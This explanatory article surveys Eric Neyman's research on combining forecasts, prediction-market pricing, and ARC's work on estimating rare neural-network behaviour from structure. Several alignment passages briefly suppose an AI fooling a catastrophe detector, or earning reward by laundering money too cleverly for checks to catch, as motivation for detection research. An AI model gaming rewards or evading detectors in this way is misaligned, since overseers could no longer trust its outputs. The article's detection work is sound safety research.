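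If $\bar{p}$ is the average of $k$ forecasts and $p_0$ is the prior, Neyman and Roughgarden's estimate is

$$p_0 + d\,(\bar{p} - p_0), \qquad d = \frac{k\left(\sqrt{3k^2-3k+1}-2\right)}{k^2-k-1}.$$

They judge a method by how much it reduces squared error compared with stating the prior. Someone who knew everything the experts know would achieve the largest possible reduction, and the table shows what share of that reduction each method guarantees.

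| Experts | Random expert | Plain average | Extremized average | Factor $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 76% | 1.29 |
| 3 | 33% | 52% | 60% | 1.41 |
| 5 | 20% | 34% | 41% | 1.53 |
| 7 | 14% | 25% | 31% | 1.58 |

The plain average does better than a random expert because either the forecasts differ a lot and averaging cancels much of the error, or they are similar and the condition implies that each is already fairly accurate. Extremizing improves on the average enough to beat every method that ignores the prior. As the number of experts grows, $d$ levels off at $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, which is a compromise between the case where experts know separate things and the case where they all know the same thing. No method can guarantee more than 76% for two experts, and the paper leaves open whether a cleverer method could do better for larger groups.

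For the eclipse, the formula moves the average of 45% away from the prior of 25%, to 51%. However, Neyman and Roughgarden designed it for quantities that can take any value, such as economic growth, and it can give impossible results for probabilities. If the prior is 10% and two experts both say 90%, it gives 113%.

Jaime Sevilla, a forecasting researcher, avoided this by applying the formula to log odds. Sevilla tested it on 899 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts, and gave recent forecasts more weight. In the results below, lower numbers are better.

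| Method | Squared error | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Neyman's factor, prior of 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |
| Neyman's factor, prior of 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Best fixed factor in hindsight (1.55), prior of 50% | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Metaculus's own method (774 questions) | 0.111 | 0.361 |
| Average of log odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Plain average | 0.122 | 0.392 |

Averaging log odds beat the plain average, and extremizing improved on both. The top row slightly overstates how well the method works, because 36% is the share of these same questions that resolved as yes, which nobody could have known in advance. The second row doesn't have this problem. A factor derived from theory did about as well as one fitted to the data, which is impressive.

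One reader doubted that the gain would last. Extremizing helps when the crowd is underconfident, and by this reader's measure Metaculus forecasts were 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% since. Neyman had reservations too. He told Sevilla that the extremizing factor should ultimately come from data, and he suspected that a better method would extremize less when the forecasts are close together, since close agreement suggests the forecasters know the same things.

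A LessWrong reader raised a more basic objection. Suppose Alice and Bob are asked whether AI will cause human extinction within a century. Alice thinks a powerful enough AI would kill everyone, but that AI can't become that powerful. Bob thinks AI will very likely become that powerful, but that anything so intelligent would be morally good. Both say about 0%, so any sensible way of combining their forecasts gives about 0%. But if they talked, they might arrive at a much higher number.

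Neyman replied that Alice's and Bob's information is probably complementary, meaning that each piece is worth more alongside the other, and that the diminishing-value assumption rules such cases out. This correctly defends the theorem, but in practice the forecasts alone don't reveal whether the assumption holds. Asking about each step separately would help. Alice and Bob would give nearly opposite answers on whether powerful AI will exist and on whether it would be deadly. Averaging their answers gives about 50% for each step, or 25% overall. If each is an expert only on the step they consider likely, the answer should be close to 100%.

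### When forecasters talk until they agree

Forecasters who talk to each other can do better than any formula for combining their forecasts. Suppose the two people who each saw a coin land heads take turns stating their estimates. The first says 2/3, which reveals that their flip was heads. The second combines this with their own flip and says 3/4. The first can then work out that the second also saw heads, and agrees.

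Robert Aumann observed in 1976 that two honest people who reason perfectly from the same prior can always reach agreement by exchanging estimates in this way. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist whose writing inspired much of Neyman's thesis, showed in 2005 that they don't need to say very much. To agree to within $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, they need to exchange a number of bits proportional to $1/(\delta\epsilon^2)$, no matter how much each of them knows. (Working out what the other person's estimate implies may still take an enormous amount of computation.)

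But people can agree and still be badly wrong. The two experts who each hold a random bit agree on 1/2 before either has spoken, although together they could work out the exact answer. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) shows that when two people nearly agree, both are close to the estimate they would have reached by sharing everything, provided their information has diminishing value. This means that one person's information is worth no more to somebody who has the other's than to somebody who doesn't, and that this remains true however far the conversation has narrowed down what each person might know.

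This condition is demanding, and Alice and Bob would probably not meet it. The result also depends on how one measures agreement. Estimates of one in a hundred and one in ten billion for a catastrophe are very close by squared error, but far apart by the measure that corresponds to the log score. Frongillo and colleagues extend both Aaronson's result and their own to that measure and many others.

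They suggest that the result also applies to prediction markets, where traders reveal some of their beliefs by buying and selling. If the traders' information has diminishing value, the price should end up reflecting all of it. This requires people to trade on their beliefs about the event, but they sometimes trade for other reasons.

### A market price that isn't a probability

In March 2025, the prediction market Polymarket opened trading on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. A "Yes" share pays $1 if he does, and a "No" share pays $1 if he doesn't. Within three days, people had wagered over $100,000, and "Yes" had settled at about 3 cents after trading as high as 5 cents. In *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?*, Neyman (2025) asks why the price was so high.

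Nobody pushed the price down because the return was too low. Buying "No" at 97 cents would have earned about 3% by the end of the year, and several readers pointed out that US government debt or a savings certificate would have paid at least as much without the risk of Polymarket being hacked. Pushing the price down to 1% would have required locking up more than $1 million to win about $13,000.

More generally, suppose an event has probability $p$, and traders could earn a return of $r$ elsewhere before the market closes. A "Yes" share is worth buying only if it costs less than $p/(1+r)$, and a "No" share only if "Yes" costs more than $(p+r)/(1+r)$. Between those prices, neither is worth buying. If $r$ is 3%, the gap runs from 48.5 to 51.5 cents for an event with a 50% chance, which hardly matters. For an impossible event it runs from 0 to 2.9 cents, so a price in that range gives almost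 no information about the probability.

This doesn't explain why anyone bought "Yes". Neyman doubts that the buyers believed in an imminent Second Coming, expected Polymarket to declare the wrong result, or were spending hundreds of dollars as a joke. He prefers a theory from Jesse Richardson, a friend who trades on Polymarket, that the buyers were betting that other traders would later need cash. In a comment under *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?*, Neyman gives the example of someone who bought "No" for 97 cents and in November sees a very good bet on the New York mayoral election. That trader would gladly sell the "No" share for 95 cents to free up the money. "Yes" would then be worth 5 cents, so someone who bought it for 3 cents could make a profit even if Christ didn't return.

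Similarly, a week before the 2024 US presidential election, shares that paid out if Kamala Harris won a safely Republican state such as Kentucky cost about 0.3 cents. On election day they cost about 1.5 cents, because people who had bet against her wanted cash for other bets. Anyone who bought a week early and sold on election day made five times their money. Neyman puts Harris's real chance in Kentucky at 0.1%, but argues that the correct price a week before the election was nearer 1.5 cents, because the shares would soon sell for that much.

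Some readers still thought the buyers were just eccentric. Another argued that "Yes" was a poor investment because its value should fall as the year goes on and "No" holders have less time left to wait. Several disputed Neyman's confidence in Polymarket's rulings, citing a market on a Ukrainian minerals deal that had paid out although no deal had been made. But a well-known trader who said they knew the largest "Yes" holders described them as very smart, and confirmed that Richardson's theory was part of the explanation. The other part was that Polymarket pays people to keep offers open, and to qualify when a price is below 10 cents, they must offer to buy as well as sell. This gives traders a reason to bid for "Yes" shares they believe are worthless.

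By the end of the year people had bet about $3.3 million on the question, and Bloomberg Law's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) put the annual return on "No" at 5.5%. Neyman had guessed that the price of "Yes" would be higher in an election year, when traders have more uses for their cash. The next such market covers 2026, a midterm election year in the US. On 12 June, "Yes" cost 2.1 cents, according to CryptoSlate's *Will Jesus Christ return before 2027?* Holding "No" from then until the end of the year would earn about 3.9% at an annual rate, far below the 16% that Neyman calculates traders were giving up in Kentucky in June 2024. One day's price is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest an unusual shortage of cash.

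## What do Neyman's posts on AI alignment argue?

Most of Neyman's writing on alignment explains research at ARC, which tries to work out how a neural network behaves from its internal structure. The usual method is to run the network on many inputs and look at the outputs, which works for common behaviour but not for rare disasters. If a network does something catastrophic on one input in a million, testing it on a million random inputs still leaves a 37% chance of never seeing the catastrophe.

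In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), Neyman describes a simple plan for making an AI safe. You build a detector that flags catastrophic outputs, search for inputs that lead the AI to produce them, and train the AI to stop. A clever enough AI might fool the detector. Neyman wants to solve another problem, which is that even with a perfect detector, the plan fails if catastrophic outputs are too rare for sampling to find.

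Suppose you look inside the detector and find that it raises the alarm only when three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and you can tell from the AI's structure that they are independent. The chance of an alarm is then $10^{-18}$. You could estimate this from about three million samples, whereas you would need about $10^{18}$ to see an actual alarm. But if the three conditions always occurred together, the chance would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion.

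Neyman doesn't expect people to understand the structure of a large network. ARC wants an explanation written in a formal language and an algorithm that turns the explanation into an estimate. The explanation could be as long as the network and just as unreadable. Most other research on interpreting neural networks looks for partial explanations that people can follow.

### Deductive estimators

In the thesis, Neyman and several ARC colleagues study this problem for Boolean circuits, which combine bits using operations such as AND, OR and NOT. A *deductive estimator* is an algorithm that takes a circuit and arguments about its structure, and estimates how often the circuit outputs 1. It resembles a program that checks proofs, except that the arguments needn't be conclusive.

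For example, a circuit might output 1 when $k$ and $k+2$ are both prime, for $k$ in a range where about 1% of numbers are prime. If the two events were independent, the circuit would output 1 for 0.01% of inputs. But a prime $k$ is odd, so $k+2$ is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to 0.02%. A prime $k$ also isn't a multiple of 3, which makes $k+2$ a multiple of 3 half the time instead of a third of the time. That lowers the estimate to 0.015%. An argument can mislead the estimator, but a better argument should be able to correct it.

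Neyman considers three properties that an estimator should have. The circuit ($x_1$ AND $x_2$) AND ($x_2$ AND $x_3$) illustrates them. It outputs 1 only when all three bits are 1, which happens one time in eight. A naive estimator treats the two brackets as independent, even though both contain $x_2$, and gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16.

- *Linearity*: the estimate for a circuit equals the average of the estimates for the two circuits you get by fixing one input at 0 and at 1. With $x_2$ fixed at 0, the naive estimator gives 0. With $x_2$ fixed at 1, it gives 1/4. The average is 1/8, not 1/16, so the naive estimator isn't linear.
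- *Respect for proofs*: if you supply a formal proof that the answer lies within certain bounds, the estimate must lie within them too. Given a proof that this circuit outputs 1 at least an eighth of the time, the estimator could no longer answer 1/16.
- *0-1 boundedness*: every estimate lies between 0 and 1.

Under standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, no efficient algorithm has all three properties. Neyman gives an efficient algorithm that has linearity and respect for proofs. It turns the arguments into linear constraints on a family of related circuits, adds the constraints that must hold between versions of the same circuit, and only then uses the specific circuit being estimated. This order matters because a linear estimator's estimate for one version must be consistent with the estimates it would have given for the others.

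Neyman would give up 0-1 boundedness because he considers it less important than the other two. That seems reasonable, since an estimate of 103% is absurd but at least visibly shows that the estimator is missing some argument, while a failure of linearity means that its estimates contradict each other. Neyman isn't satisfied with the algorithm either, because irrelevant arguments can easily change its estimates. His thesis leaves open whether a better algorithm exists.

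For alignment, the aim of this work is to tell apart different reasons for the same behaviour. If people trained an AI to manage money, rewarding it for profits that pass some basic legal checks, it might earn the same high reward by investing well or by laundering money too cleverly for the checks to catch. The explanation for the reward would differ between the two cases. One LessWrong reader suggested training another neural network to do the estimating, since it would only need to have the three properties approximately, but noted that this network might be deceptive too.

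### Does every coincidence have a reason?

A deductive estimator is useful only if surprising behaviour has an explanation. In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (February 2025), Neyman starts from mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for instance, there should be an explanation that makes this unsurprising, even if it isn't a proof. ARC developed a formal version of the principle in 2023, and Neyman's post made it public.

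The formal version concerns *reversible circuits*, whose output always determines their input. Take a reversible circuit with $3n$ input bits and $3n$ output bits, and say that it has property P if no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros. If the circuit shuffles bit strings at random, each of these inputs has a $2^{-n}$ chance of giving an output that also ends in $n$ zeros. The chance that none of them does is about

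$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

When $n$ is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and roughly a thousand of their outputs should too. The chance that none do is about 1 in $10^{445}$. With enough circuits, one might still have the property by luck, but $e^{2^n}$ grows much faster than the number of circuits. Neyman suggests random circuits with $n^2$ layers of $n$ gates, and when $n$ is 17 or more, there are too few of these to expect even one to have the property by luck.

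Yet some circuits do have property P. One example flips every bit, so an input ending in zeros gives an output ending in ones. Neyman conjectures that every circuit with the property has some structure that explains it, and that a computer can check the explanation. More exactly, he conjectures that there is a verifier that takes a circuit and a string of advice, and that some advice makes it accept each circuit with property P, while no advice makes it accept 99% of random reversible circuits. The length of the advice and the verifier's running time must both be polynomial in the size of the circuit, which rules out checking every input.

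ARC's earlier attempts at a formal statement failed. One used ordinary circuits with a single output bit, and the coincidence was that the circuit always outputs 1. This failed because deep random circuits of that kind often give the same output for every input, and a verifier could do well without any advice by trying a few inputs.

### Why 99%?

The 99% clause allows the verifier to make mistakes, some of which are unavoidable. A circuit that leaves the first $n$ bits alone and scrambles the other $2n$ has only $2^n$ separate chances to turn an input ending in zeros into an output ending in zeros, so it has property P by luck about 37% of the time. If nothing in their structure distinguishes the lucky circuits from the rest, the verifier has to accept all circuits of this kind.

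If the clause said 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the class where every "no" does. From any ordinary circuit $D$, one can build a reversible circuit that leaves its last $n$ bits alone when $D$ outputs 1 and flips them when $D$ outputs 0. This reversible circuit has property P exactly when $D$ never outputs 1, though the post's footnote has this the wrong way round. A verifier that made no mistakes would therefore mean that short proofs exist whenever a circuit never outputs 1, and most complexity theorists think such proofs don't always exist.

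ARC's researchers also think that NP and coNP differ. But they believe that 99% is far easier to achieve, because the verifier only has to spot non-random structure in a circuit that might give it the property. Neyman told LessWrong readers that the figure was a "kind-of lazy" way to state a bold conjecture without working out how the error rate should depend on everything else. He suspects that the verifier could be right about all but an exponentially small fraction of circuits.

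*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a follow-up on LessWrong, describes a way to reduce the verifier's mistaken acceptances. After the verifier accepts a circuit, you convert the circuit into another one and run the verifier again. The conversion preserves whether an accepted circuit has property P, so circuits that have it always pass again. The follow-up also assumes that some fixed fraction of the mistaken acceptances fail each time. If a tenth fail, 88 rounds reduce the error rate from 1% to one in a million. However, the running time could be enormous. If each conversion squared the size of the circuit, the running time after 88 rounds would be a polynomial of degree above $10^{26}$.

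Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, found this amplified version plausible, so it didn't reduce Hilton's confidence in the original. Neyman hadn't thought enough about the extra assumption to judge it. The follow-up's author is inclined to think the conjecture is false.

Several other readers doubted it too. One argued that most mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than checking them, and that mathematicians overlook this because they study unusually tidy questions. Hilton replied that the principle doesn't cover ordinary coincidences. If about a thousand statements each have a 1% chance of being true, around ten should be true for no reason, but property P is so unlikely that no circuit should have it by chance.

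Another reader asked why a circuit picked at random from those with property P should have a short explanation. Neyman answered that ARC had tried this with small circuits and that their structure was obvious at a glance. This is only mild evidence, because a small circuit has little room for complicated structure.

Nobody has refuted the conjecture, and there doesn't seem to be a proof of it either. The conjecture is true if NP = coNP, so refuting it would also prove that P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem. Neyman doesn't expect a proof of the conjecture. He thinks that even if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics probably can't rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

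Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, proposed a version of the conjecture for neural networks and were agnostic about whether it is true. They showed that wide random networks give nearly independent outputs for different inputs if the function applied at each unit averages zero on normally distributed inputs. The property they treat as rare is that none of the $2^n$ inputs makes all $n$ outputs negative. As stated, however, this property isn't rare. Each input has a $2^{-n}$ chance of making every output negative, so by ARC's way of counting, about 37% of random networks would have the property. No verifier could accept all of those and still reject 99% of networks. Applying the property to only half of the outputs would fix the statement.

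### Competing with sampling

The conjecture doesn't specify how accurate an estimate from structure has to be. In 2025 ARC adopted a benchmark, which Neyman calls the *matching sampling principle*. You can estimate a network's average output by running it on $N$ random inputs and averaging the results. Neyman believes that for every type of network, there is an estimator that takes no longer than this (up to a constant factor) and has no larger an expected squared error. The estimator can use an explanation about as long as the network's list of weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

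The full principle has the estimator answer randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't simply state the answer. The estimator must also be *mechanistic*, ARC's newer word for deductive. The word has no formal definition, but the main rule is that the estimator must never assume that unchecked behaviour resembles what it has checked.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of its researchers, has a good example. Every number up to $2^{30}$ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Someone who samples 100 numbers would divide the sum of those scores by 100. A mechanistic estimator would divide the same sum by $2^{30}$, because it counts each unchecked number as 0 until there is a reason to do otherwise.

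This works very well if the scores behave like independent coin tosses. The average of 100 tosses is typically about 0.1 away from 0, while the average of a billion is almost exactly 0. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, implies that the total of the scores is about as small as it would be for coin tosses.

Neyman defends the principle by arguing that structure should always make up for the lack of samples. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, although a naive argument gives 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If the difference isn't due to chance, something in the circuit's structure must explain it. Perhaps the circuit's parts share inputs, as in the small circuit above, and the explanation can include this fact. Or perhaps only ten of the bits matter, in which case the estimator can check all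 1,024 combinations of them, which takes about a tenth as many evaluations as sampling. This argument relies on the no-coincidence principle, so anyone who rejects that principle has little reason to accept the argument.

An explanation is useful only if someone can find it. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its outputs, and someone could scramble a network's weights in the same way. ARC therefore hopes to watch the network during training and build the explanation as structure appears. If this cost as much as the training itself, the total cost would double, which Neyman calls "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe".

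### Results so far

By late 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had a mechanistic algorithm that competed with sampling at estimating how much of space lies on a given side of each of several random planes. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends these methods to related problems, such as counting the solutions of random logic puzzles.

The strongest result so far is about neural networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a simple network made of successive layers. They thank Neyman, who isn't an author, for work that helped inspire the project. Their algorithm starts from the known distribution of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the average activity of each unit and how pairs of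 units vary together, without running any inputs through the network. More accurate versions add corrections for groups of three or four units.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for a network with $n$ units per layer and a fixed number of layers, the algorithm can reach a given accuracy about $n$ times faster than sampling if that accuracy is high enough. The proof covers units that apply a polynomial function, but the experiments used the more common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With 256 units per layer and the same amount of computation, the best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less with four. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling.

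The algorithm was especially good at rare events. With roughly the computation needed for 5,695 samples, its typical error was under 30% for events with a chance of about 1 in 570,000. It still beat the alternatives for events almost a hundred times rarer. Sampling with the same amount of computation would almost never produce such an event, and its estimates would be worse than guessing zero.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithm does less well on running time, because the current code spends most of its time on a small share of the operations. A bigger limitation is that the networks are untrained, so they contain no learned structure to explain. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train one small network to imitate another. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees hold only for random weights.

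At the end of 2025, Neyman reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer where training adjusts only the final weights. In a 2026 account, the researcher from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning learned structure into advice for an estimator, and would take continued failure as "a huge red flag". ARC also hopes to detect when an AI's output looks good for the wrong reasons, which would address the cleverly fooled detector, but the researcher can't say how this would work and suspects that nobody else at ARC can either. ARC has started a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve its algorithms for random networks.

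### What should come after alignment

Neyman doubts that human control of AI would guarantee a good future. In a memo written in January 2024 for the Summit on Existential Security, Neyman supposes that people have built an aligned superintelligence and asks what should happen next. Neyman later published the memo at the suggestion of the philosopher Will MacAskill.

In 2025, writing in a personal capacity, Neyman urged readers to donate to the congressional campaigns of Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, the state legislators behind New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53. Neyman later posted an appeal by an anonymous writer who considers these two laws the only ones in the US aimed at catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI systems.
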